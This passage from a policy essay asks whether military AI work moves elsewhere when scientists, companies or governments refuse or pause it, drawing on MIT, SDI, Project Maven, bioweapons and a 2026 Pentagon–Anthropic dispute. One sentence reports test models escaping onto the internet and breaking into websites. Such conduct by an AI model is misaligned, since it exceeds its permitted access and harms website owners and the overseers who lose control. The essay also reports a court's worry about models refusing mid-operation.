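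This was mostly a withdrawal by the state under political pressure, of which the Mansfield Amendment was a part, so it cannot show what a refusal by scientists would have done. It does suggest that five or ten years is too short to judge the effects of separating universities from defence. Trident I relied on engineers whom MIT had already trained, and the harm came later, when there were fewer new people to hire.

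### The pledge against "Star Wars"

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles that would rely partly on lasers and other weapons in space. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars", soon began recruiting academics. Physicists responded by collecting signatures for a promise, whose wording the American Physical Society has preserved, "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

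After a year the pledge had 6,500 signatures, 3,700 from university faculty and 2,800 from graduate students, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The signatories included 57% of the faculty in the country's 20 leading physics departments. Kogut, one of the organisers, later put the total at nearly 7,000 in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. More than 500 British scientists made a similar pledge, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*.

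The pledge seems to have failed to deprive the programme of staff. SDI's chief scientist, James Ionson, said it would have no effect, since most signatories worked in fields the programme did not need. A spokesman said the office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only a tenth of them. Even if half of those proposals had been withdrawn, the office would still have had five for every grant. Both men had a reason to belittle the boycott, and the number of proposals does not measure their quality. But Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who spoke for the campaign, also conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

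The organisers also wanted to persuade Congress that serious scientists did not believe in the project. One of the pledge's objections was that university participation would lend SDI legitimacy. Around the same time, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the programme, commissioned a survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists, who opposed SDI by nearly two to one (Physics Today, 1986). In 1987 an American Physical Society study questioned several of SDI's basic assumptions about beam weapons (Gwynne, *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*).

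David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on the computers that would run its missile defence. He argued that nobody could ever trust the software, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a nuclear war. The rest of the panel continued and concluded that the software was feasible if SDI designed the whole system around the software's limits.

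Congress repeatedly gave SDI less than the president requested. The Clinton administration closed it in 1993, after it had spent about $30 billion without building the shield that Reagan had described. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the technology had turned out to be extremely hard. A shortage of physicists was probably not the reason SDI failed. The boycott may have strengthened the doubts in Congress, but there is no good way to separate its influence from that of the Soviet collapse and the technical difficulties.

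### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google was among the companies that supplied the software, through a contractor called ECS Federal. When the arrangement became public in March 2018, several employees resigned and thousands signed a petition against it, according to The Intercept (2019). Google announced on 1 June that it would not renew the contract. Its executives had said the deal was worth $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

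Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the company's contract ended in 2019, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project. The Maven team then kept using the algorithms, and another company maintained them. The protest had not prevented this maintenance, which continued until Apple bought the second company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

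By then the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives. Microsoft and Amazon stepped in after Google, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. Anduril, a young defence company, had won a Maven contract the same year Google withdrew, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). Palantir, which makes software for combining data from many sources, was building the platform on which soldiers would see Maven's results. One member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel had described Google's withdrawal as close to treason, according to The Next Web (2019).

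Maven went far beyond its original purpose. The Army began testing it for targeting in 2020. In 2022 American forces used it to find Russian targets for Ukraine, and on the busiest day they sent Ukraine 267 targets. It has since spread to every branch of the US armed forces.

It is unclear whether Google's departure slowed any of this. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and a member of the Maven team later wrote that the victims would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. The strike had not involved Maven, and his claim assumes both a substantial delay and software good enough to have prevented the mistake. In Maven's early deployment in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong and soldiers at first disconnected it, so the project also had problems unrelated to the protest. Some delay is plausible, since a new supplier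 has to learn the job, but nobody has estimated it convincingly.

Google itself later returned to military work. It had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped the promise less than seven years later. After it took a new Pentagon contract in 2026, its employees appeared to have much less leverage than before (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

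### When governments stopped the work

In the cases so far, scientists or companies refused work that the state wanted to continue. A legally binding pause would be different, because the state would have decided to stop. Two cases from biology are closer to such a pause.

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and three months later he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its stocks by 1973 and turned part of its main biological weapons centre, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, over to cancer research. The armed forces kept only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. In 1975 Senate investigators learned that CIA officials had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the order. But as far as anyone has been able to establish, no large secret programme replaced the one Nixon closed.

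Nixon's order barred the military from pursuing biological weapons, but the military had little desire for them anyway. They act slowly and depend on the weather, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little need of them. Generals might be much less willing to give up frontier AI if they expected it to help them win wars.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of these weapons but does not provide for inspections, and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who learned to produce anthrax and smallpox in huge quantities. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad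 meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

People who doubt that a treaty could restrain military AI have good reason to cite this case. The Soviet government signed a ban, broke it on an enormous scale and hid the violation for most of two decades, with help from factories that also had a civilian use. The case is weaker evidence for displacement. American restraint did not create the Soviet programme, which was already decades old when Nixon made his announcement and which the Soviet government had never intended to end. No American scientists or contracts moved there.

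The second case concerns research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to learn how they might evolve. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The pause covered both defence and civilian agencies, but the head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

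The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main civilian funder of American medical research, had paused 21 projects. It later exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. The rest stayed on hold, some until after the pause ended in December 2017, when a new review process replaced it. No defence agency is publicly known to have used the exemption.

Nearly half of the affected projects were exempted under a clause that seems to have been written for emergencies. The exemptions went to civilian scientists, who were publicly named. There is no sign in this case that the armed forces were waiting to take over work that civilians had to stop. But they may have had no use for these experiments, so the case is better evidence of how broadly exemptions can be applied than of what armed forces want.

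### Who moved, and who was needed

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Who held back | Did the work move? | Delay | Did the programme reach its goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT laboratory, 1969–73 | The university | Yes, along with the engineers | Little visible | Yes, Trident I entered service in 1979 |
| Stanford and SRI, 1969–70 | The university | Yes for SRI, partly for the campus contracts | Months for the contracts known to have moved | No single goal; SRI stayed in defence work |
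| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | Nearly 7,000 scientists | Other scientists took the money | None visible | No, mainly for other reasons |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google | Yes, to other companies | Disputed | Yes, it was in wide use after 2022 |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | The government | No, apart from a small hidden stock | Permanent stop | The government gave up the goal |
| Virus research, 2014–17 | Federal funders | No sign of it; NIH exempted ten projects | Up to three years or more for the others | Work resumed under new rules |

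In the first four cases, the military still wanted the work and found someone else to do it. In the last two, the government had decided to stop the work, and its armed forces mostly complied. The people who refused were rarely the ones the military needed most. MIT and Stanford owned their laboratories but did not supply the expertise, and most of the physicists who boycotted SDI worked on other subjects. Google came closest to being a supplier the military needed, and Maven is the only one of the first four cases in which anyone involved has claimed a serious delay.

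Six cases are far too few to establish a general law. All four refusals were partial, with other suppliers still free to agree, so the cases are good evidence for substitution but cannot show what happens when everyone capable of the work stops at once. In all four, the Pentagon found another contractor or kept the same one under a new owner, rather than doing the work itself. A general pause on frontier AI would remove that option unless a company defied the pause or the law allowed military contracts.

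### Refusals that left little trace

The four refusals are famous partly because something happened afterwards, and historians can easily miss refusals after which the project ended. The resulting error can be large. Suppose there were 20 refusals, and the work ended in ten cases and moved in the other ten. If historians noticed nine of the cases in which it moved but only three of those in which it ended, the work would appear to move 75% of the time, when the true figure was 50%.

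Clear cases in which a refusal itself ended a military programme are hard to find. One possible case is Project Camelot, a multimillion-dollar US Army plan to pay social scientists to study the causes of revolutions. In 1965 the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who was teaching in Chile, refused an invitation to take part and told his colleagues that the Army was funding the project. The Chilean press and parliament were outraged, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled it that July. Galtung's refusal helped to end the project, but mainly by causing a diplomatic scandal, since the Army could have hired other sociologists. Research on the subject also continued, with SRI still studying counterinsurgency for the Pentagon at the end of the decade.

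In April 1957, when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted nuclear weapons for the new West German army, 18 leading physicists declared that none of them would help to make, test or use such weapons. They included Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, so a West German bomb project would have lacked much of the country's best scientific talent. West Germany never built a bomb, but it had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make one on its own soil, and American nuclear weapons protected it. A secret plan to develop weapons jointly with France and Italy collapsed in 1958 when Charles de Gaulle withdrew France. The physicists' refusal may have made a national programme less attractive, but West Germany had several other reasons not to start one.

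Neither project ended solely because it lacked scientists. Such endings may be rare, or they may go unnoticed. People also have motives to exaggerate the effect of a refusal. After the Second World War, some German physicists encouraged the idea that they had held back from giving Hitler a bomb, which most historians doubt. The bias towards cases in which the work moved elsewhere is probably stronger than the bias from exaggeration, because most abandoned projects have no famous physicist to publicise them.

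### How frontier AI differs

Most of the refused work cost little compared with frontier AI. Before Maven began, one of its founders paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on drone videos, and the demonstration helped win approval for the project. At $2 an hour for each chip, the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 100 days would cost $48 million, or 400 times as much, excluding engineers' pay. Stanford's $800,000 in contracts could move with 25 people to a new employer because the work needed little more than those people and some equipment.

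The main source of funding has also changed. According to Communications of the ACM, ARPA spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, so a laboratory that refused its money would have hurt itself far more than ARPA. The Pentagon was already paying half of the Instrumentation Laboratory's bills when MIT divested it, and only had to keep paying. The leading AI companies today get most of their money from commercial customers and investors. If a pause cut off that income, a military that wanted the same work would have to replace it.

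Biological weapons are much easier to hide than a frontier training run is today, because a plant that makes vaccines can also make anthrax and does not need a power station's worth of electricity. The Soviet deception would therefore be harder to repeat with frontier AI, at least while training needs so many chips, although inspectors might still struggle to tell what a known data centre was doing. The virus pause was also easier to enforce than a pause on AI training would be, because the NIH paid for the experiments and had a list of them. AI companies pay for their own training runs, so a government could not stop them just by withholding grants.

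The most important factor is how much the military depends on a few suppliers. SDI had ten proposals for every grant it could afford. Maven could choose among large and small companies because many engineers in 2018 knew how to train software to recognise a truck. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, note that a handful of countries have historically dominated the expertise, data and chip manufacturing behind military AI. They are writing about autonomous weapons, which they expect to spread anyway, and they consider restrictions on hardware futile. Only a few companies can train frontier models, so a joint refusal would leave the Pentagon with far fewer alternatives than it had in 1986 or 2018. A refusal by one company would still have much the same effect as Google's.

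For supporters of a pause, the MIT case is the most worrying precedent. If a law stopped commercial frontier development but exempted defence, a company's owners could separate a division whose engineers wanted to continue, give it the models and data centres, and let it work only for the Pentagon. The armed forces would then have an existing laboratory and team, provided that the engineers were willing, the owner let them go, and the Pentagon had enough money to cover costs that millions of customers had previously helped to pay.

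## What the Pentagon did in 2026 when AI companies held back

In 2026 the Pentagon faced a partial refusal from Anthropic, a company that trains frontier models, while it relied on Anthropic's model for secret work and was about to use it in a war. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, much as it had with Google in 2018. Later in the year some AI companies also slowed their own development. This tests the displacement argument more directly, but each slowdown has so far lasted only weeks.

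### From contract to blacklist

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, for different parts of the department, according to AFN's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам*. That September, The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington* reported that Anthropic's model, Claude, was in some cases the only advanced system cleared for top-secret use.

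The department used Claude Gov, a special version with looser terms than the public product. The terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon had granted the company a top-secret clearance with the same two limits in place.

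The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform. The Pentagon wanted Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that existing law was written without anticipating the surveillance AI makes possible. From December, Emil Michael, the under secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft wording by email. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered an "any lawful use" clause for every departmental contract for AI services.

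Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other vendors and that none would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses, and threatened two penalties if it refused. The department could designate the company a supply chain risk, which would let it exclude Anthropic's products from defence work. Or it could obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

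Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. A day later the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department's chief information officer ordered its removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

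Over the following months, the Pentagon widened its choice of suppliers. In May it reached agreements with eight other firms. In June the presidential memorandum on AI in national security repeated the order to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil in August. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved away from Anthropic by 10 September (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

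### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The judges did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic could not take new defence contracts while the cases continued, but could keep working for other agencies.

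| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Anthropic's restrictions | Not sabotage by an adversary | A way to "manipulate" the product |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The refusal of a contract term led to the designation |
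| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Harmless error |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, pointed out that the government had abandoned much of its original justification. It had claimed that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, then accepted that the company could not. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining claim was that the department could not trust Anthropic because of the company's "hostile manner" in the press. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's conduct. Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential days before calling it a danger, and his department kept negotiating afterwards, telling the company "we are very close here".

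Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that the government had acted unlawfully by trying to punish the company well beyond its defence contracts.

The appeals court was interpreting a broader law, which covers the risk that anyone might sabotage a product, add harmful functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the other items on the list imply bad intent, so "manipulate" should too. The majority disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do for the military by training it to decline certain tasks, and that the company's reasons for doing so are irrelevant. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters'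 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The laws' different wording explains why one designation could fall and the other survive, but not why the courts disagreed over free speech. Mondaq notes that both decisions rest on the same facts and record, yet Lin concluded that criticism of the government had led to the penalties, while the appeals court found no connection.

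The majority's reasoning also has a practical weakness. The two limits that caused the dispute were contract terms, which could not make Claude shut down during an operation. Training could do that, but Anthropic also trained the model that the Pentagon had cleared and praised. The court cited earlier cases in which Claude had refused government requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since fixed those problems. In one case, described in the California order, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model.

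The Pentagon's concern is still reasonable in principle, because a commander cannot easily predict what a model will refuse to do, and Congress and the courts are supposed to set the limits on lawful military action. But the concern applies to any model a company trains to refuse some requests, so it gives little reason to single out Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

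The petition was still pending two days later. Such petitions usually fail, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has better odds than most because the issue is new, one judge dissented and another court disagreed. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of defence work, including work by contractors, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

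### How long it took to replace Claude

Accounts of the switch differ. Michael said on 10 September that all the work on Maven Smart System, the intelligence and targeting platform that Palantir runs, had moved "months ago". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude around the end of September, for intelligence work and operations against Iran, and multiple sources said Claude was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

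Both accounts could be partly true. Michael did not explain what he was counting, and 90% of systems could have moved while a few heavily used ones had not. But his account of Maven is hard to reconcile with what the BBC's sources said. He had an obvious interest in making the switch look easy. Many of the sources were anonymous, and some were contractors, who may have had reasons to prefer the old arrangement.

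The Pentagon took 220 days from Hegseth's announcement to say that it had stopped, a little over seven months rather than the six he had allowed. Mondaq reported that the department later worked to a deadline of 30 September, and the Air Force told contractors they could disregard its removal order for now. Both suggest that the first timetable was too ambitious. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown's CSET, told the BBC that the delay showed these tools are "not just plug and play".

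Seven months is a long time in this industry because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. That small gap also means the Pentagon may not have lost much capability, since a rival model that was slightly worse than Claude in March could have been better by October. Michael said, without giving measurements, that soldiers who tried newer versions of ChatGPT on Maven preferred them to Claude, and that Grok was much faster than either. A former senior official, who also gave no measurements, told the BBC that there had been concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools.

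An unnamed official whom Vincent interviewed pays for Claude at home and said that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The difference came mostly from restrictions on GenAI.mil, which did not let the official build agents, connect other software to the model or use it inside an email inbox. It had little to do with the replacement of Claude, which would have had the same problems on that platform. GenAI.mil is also unclassified, whereas the difficult migration was on classified systems. The complaint is better evidence that buying a good model does not give a department all the benefits that private customers get from it.

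The ban also has gaps. Contractors don't have to remove Claude from defence work until they receive written instructions, and they may keep using it in unrelated business. The procurement rules also allow waivers. In November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This claim is narrower than the October statement that all use had stopped.

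The clearest exception is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding weaknesses in software. In May Michael called it "a separate national security moment" and said that the whole government was dealing with it. The California court found in August that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees had used Mythos models throughout the dispute. The government seems to have been far more willing to give up Anthropic's general-purpose assistant than the one capability it thought was hard to get elsewhere.

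### What the refusal tested

The dispute was a mild test of how well the Pentagon copes with refusal. Google, OpenAI and xAI had held contracts since July 2025, so the Pentagon already had other frontier developers to turn to when its talks with Anthropic ended. Anthropic also kept supplying Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, and the department required Anthropic to keep providing the model for up to six months. The Pentagon had also kept Google's algorithms for Project Maven after Google left, so the armed forces did not have to do without the technology in either case while they looked for a replacement.

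Anthropic could not have switched off the copies of its model already running on classified networks. This supports the claim that the military would carry on, but only by using the existing model until it is out of date or the licence and the courts prevent it. The military would still need the developer to train new versions.

It is hard to say which limits the Pentagon refused to accept, because OpenAI says that its defence contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. If the terms are equivalent, the department replaced one supplier with another that has almost the same restrictions. OpenAI's July statement of principles, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, suggests a difference in attitude, describing the role of AI companies as "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone". The dispute may therefore have been mostly about who makes the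 final decisions. However, OpenAI is describing its own contracts, and an exception for lawful orders could give similar wording a quite different meaning.

Michael has described the disagreement more broadly, telling CNBC that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its software for weapons development or battlefield management. The Decoder had reported a ban on weapons development in September 2025, but according to the California court's undisputed facts, Anthropic later agreed to drop all its restrictions except the two limits. Michael may have been thinking of the older terms, or of military work that he believes the remaining limits would obstruct.

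The refusal also showed how little influence the Pentagon has as a customer. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $100 million a year, and the company went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which got half its money from the Pentagon, could never have refused its sponsor that way. The threat to Anthropic was to the rest of its business, and it presented evidence that other customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The California court has since blocked the broadest of the government's measures, but another company considering a refusal would still have reason to worry.

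Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, even though their employers were willing to take its place. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed in support. The Pentagon still replaced Anthropic with its rivals, because it needed agreement only from those companies' managers.

Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the department should always have several. This is sensible protection against a single refusal. If four suppliers each had a 20% chance of refusing in a given year and decided independently, the chance that all four would refuse is 0.2^4, or 0.16%, about once in 625 years. But having more suppliers would help very little in a joint pause or under a law that stopped frontier training, because their decisions would not be independent.

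The Pentagon's legal powers would also work differently against a general pause. A supply chain designation removes a company's products from defence work, so it would be a weak threat against a company that has stopped making new ones. The Defense Production Act would be more relevant, because the government could use it to order companies to do the work they had voluntarily paused. Hegseth threatened to use the Act to get an existing model on better terms. Ordering a company to train a new one would be far more ambitious, since the government would need the active help of researchers who could resign.

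### When companies slowed themselves down

Anthropic's refusal concerned how the Pentagon could use Claude and did not weaken or delay the next model. Development was affected later in the year, when OpenAI and Anthropic held back some training and releases between July and September. In September, both companies' chief executives joined the calls to "pace the frontier". Since July, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all reported that models under test had done things their developers had not expected or had forbidden. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that some of the models had reached the internet and broken into websites.

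On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay each new model's training on large datasets by six weeks to do extra work on its values and safeguards. The rule applies until January, when the company will review it and may extend it. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguard development. Amodei said that no known or suspected incident at the company had prompted the decision.

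These pauses left the Pentagon with almost nothing to replace. The models it had already bought kept working, and it was moving classified work onto them during the same months. ChatGPT still joined GenAI.mil in August despite OpenAI's restraint. Anthropic's six-week delay affects future versions of a model that the department has already removed from its war work. A defence ministry that wants a better model can wait six weeks much more easily than it can build one. Even the 100-day training run in the earlier example would take more than twice as long as the delay, not counting the time needed to assemble the chips and staff.

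The Pentagon's documented response in this period was to buy and install company models. Neither Michael nor Cameron Stanley, the department's top AI officer, proposed a government training programme in their September remarks. That is only slight evidence against displacement, because the department would have had little reason to start one for so short a gap. If it had decided in August to start one, the first visible signs, such as unusual hiring or large chip orders, might not have appeared by December.

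A longer pause would make American officials less willing to wait for the companies, mainly because they fear China. Anthropic estimates that it is six to twelve months ahead of the leading Chinese developers. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead if Chinese companies kept their current pace. Four such delays in a row would take 24 weeks, nearly all of a six-month lead. Delays to models that Anthropic develops in parallel would not add up in this way, and other American companies could stay ahead if they did not adopt the same rule. But if all the American companies stopped for a year, officials would probably expect Chinese models to catch up, and waiting for the companies to resume would no longer seem safe.

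## AI models that armed forces have built or adapted themselves

If a defence ministry no longer thought it safe to wait for the companies, it would have to rely on its own models. Several armed forces already have language models with military names. Most of these are adaptations of models that companies trained, though news reports often describe them as home-built.

A language model's *weights*, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers of closed models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, keep the weights private or supply them under contract. Anyone can download, run and further train *open-weight* models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, because their developers publish the weights. Officials often call these models "open source".

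| System | Who made it | Type | Underlying model | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | US Air Force | Adaptation, by wrapping | Commercial tools | Closed on 31 December 2025 |
| CamoGPT | US Army | Adaptation, by wrapping | Llama 3.3 in early 2025, with 70 billion parameters | Returned to research use |
| Defense Llama | Scale AI, a contractor | Adaptation, by fine-tuning | Llama 3 | Offered to US agencies from November 2024 |
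| Arabic model | Israel's Unit 8200 | Unclear | Not disclosed | Still in training in late 2024 |
| ChatBIT | Chinese researchers, some of them military | Adaptation, by fine-tuning | An early Llama, with 13 billion parameters | Unclear whether anyone used it |
| DeepSeek-based systems | Chinese arms makers and universities | Adaptation | DeepSeek's models | Some on display, others only proposed |

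### Chatbots for American soldiers

The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT in June 2024 and named it after NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network. The software combined a language model with *retrieval-augmented generation*, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025). When a user asks a question, this method searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then answer from an Air Force manual that was not in its training data, without any change to its weights.

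An Air Force spokesperson described NIPRGPT as a set of commercial tools that industry had put together with the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. In its launch statement, the laboratory called it an "experimental bridge" that people could use while the Air Force looked at maturing products from industry.

*Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that NIPRGPT had 80,000 users after three months and 700,000 by the end. The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025. Chiulli, the official who made that decision, told the magazine that a survey had found soldiers using experimental chatbots in ways that put Army data at risk.

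The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT during 2026. After the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, the service brought the closure forward to 31 December, when the current contract ended. Users had three weeks to move, and DefenseScoop found that the Air Force had given them no tool to export their work.

The Army's CamoGPT began in June 2024 as a quick response to ChatGPT. The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center built it so that the underlying model could be changed. By early 2025 it ran on Llama 3.3. Speaking for the centre in *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials*, Schmitz called that model "expendable" if a better one appeared. Meta had released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, a day after OpenAI released o1, which was clearly better at mathematics and science. CamoGPT was therefore only months behind the frontier.

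Catching up that far took very few people. In the US Army's *Army Intelligence*, one data engineer described a team of three service members, four contracted software developers and a contracted technical lead. The team wrote the software around the model, including features for searching documents and calling other programs. Meta had already trained the model itself, which was the expensive part.

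The Army's CamoGPT is still running, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026). But in 2025 the Army opened a separate workspace that now offers more than 23 approved models from industry, and CamoGPT went back to being a research tool. The Marine Corps was moving from its older systems to GenAI.mil, while the Coast Guard kept improving its own platform, Ask Hamilton.

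The services dropped these systems or gave them a smaller role because they could get better products elsewhere. Their choices are therefore better evidence of what the armed forces preferred than of what they could have built. If civilian developers paused, there would eventually be no newer commercial product to move to, and a small team that could adapt an old model would become more valuable.

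Defense Llama went further because its developer, Scale AI, changed the model itself. The company, which prepares training data for AI companies, wanted a version of Llama that would answer military questions. Its manager, Tadross, told DefenseScoop (2024) that an officer planning an exercise would slam the laptop shut if the model recommended a diplomatic solution. His team collected military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policies, then applied *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. To adjust the model's tone, the team asked people to rate its replies and trained it to produce the kind those people preferred.

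Fine-tuning takes very little computing power compared with the original training. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens, enough for about a thousand long manuals, would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 150,000 times less. An armed force that can easily afford the second sum may be nowhere near able to afford the first.

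### The Arabic model of Unit 8200

The best-documented candidate for a model built by a military itself comes from Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence and cyber unit. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, cites three security sources who confirmed the project. An officer named Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as the project's leader, had already described it in a little-noticed lecture in 2024.

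The Israeli military had tried something similar before. Poulson reports in *Microsoft and Google have been working closely with the Israeli military's Computer* that the departing commander of Lotem, an army technology unit, said in April 2023 that it had started too early on a ChatGPT-like system for choosing targets.

According to Sayedoff, the army set up a team to study language models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The team made little progress at first. OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit install it on an offline network, and existing models could handle formal written Arabic but not the spoken dialects that the unit listens to. The army later bought access to OpenAI's model through Microsoft's cloud service, but that didn't solve the problem of dialects.

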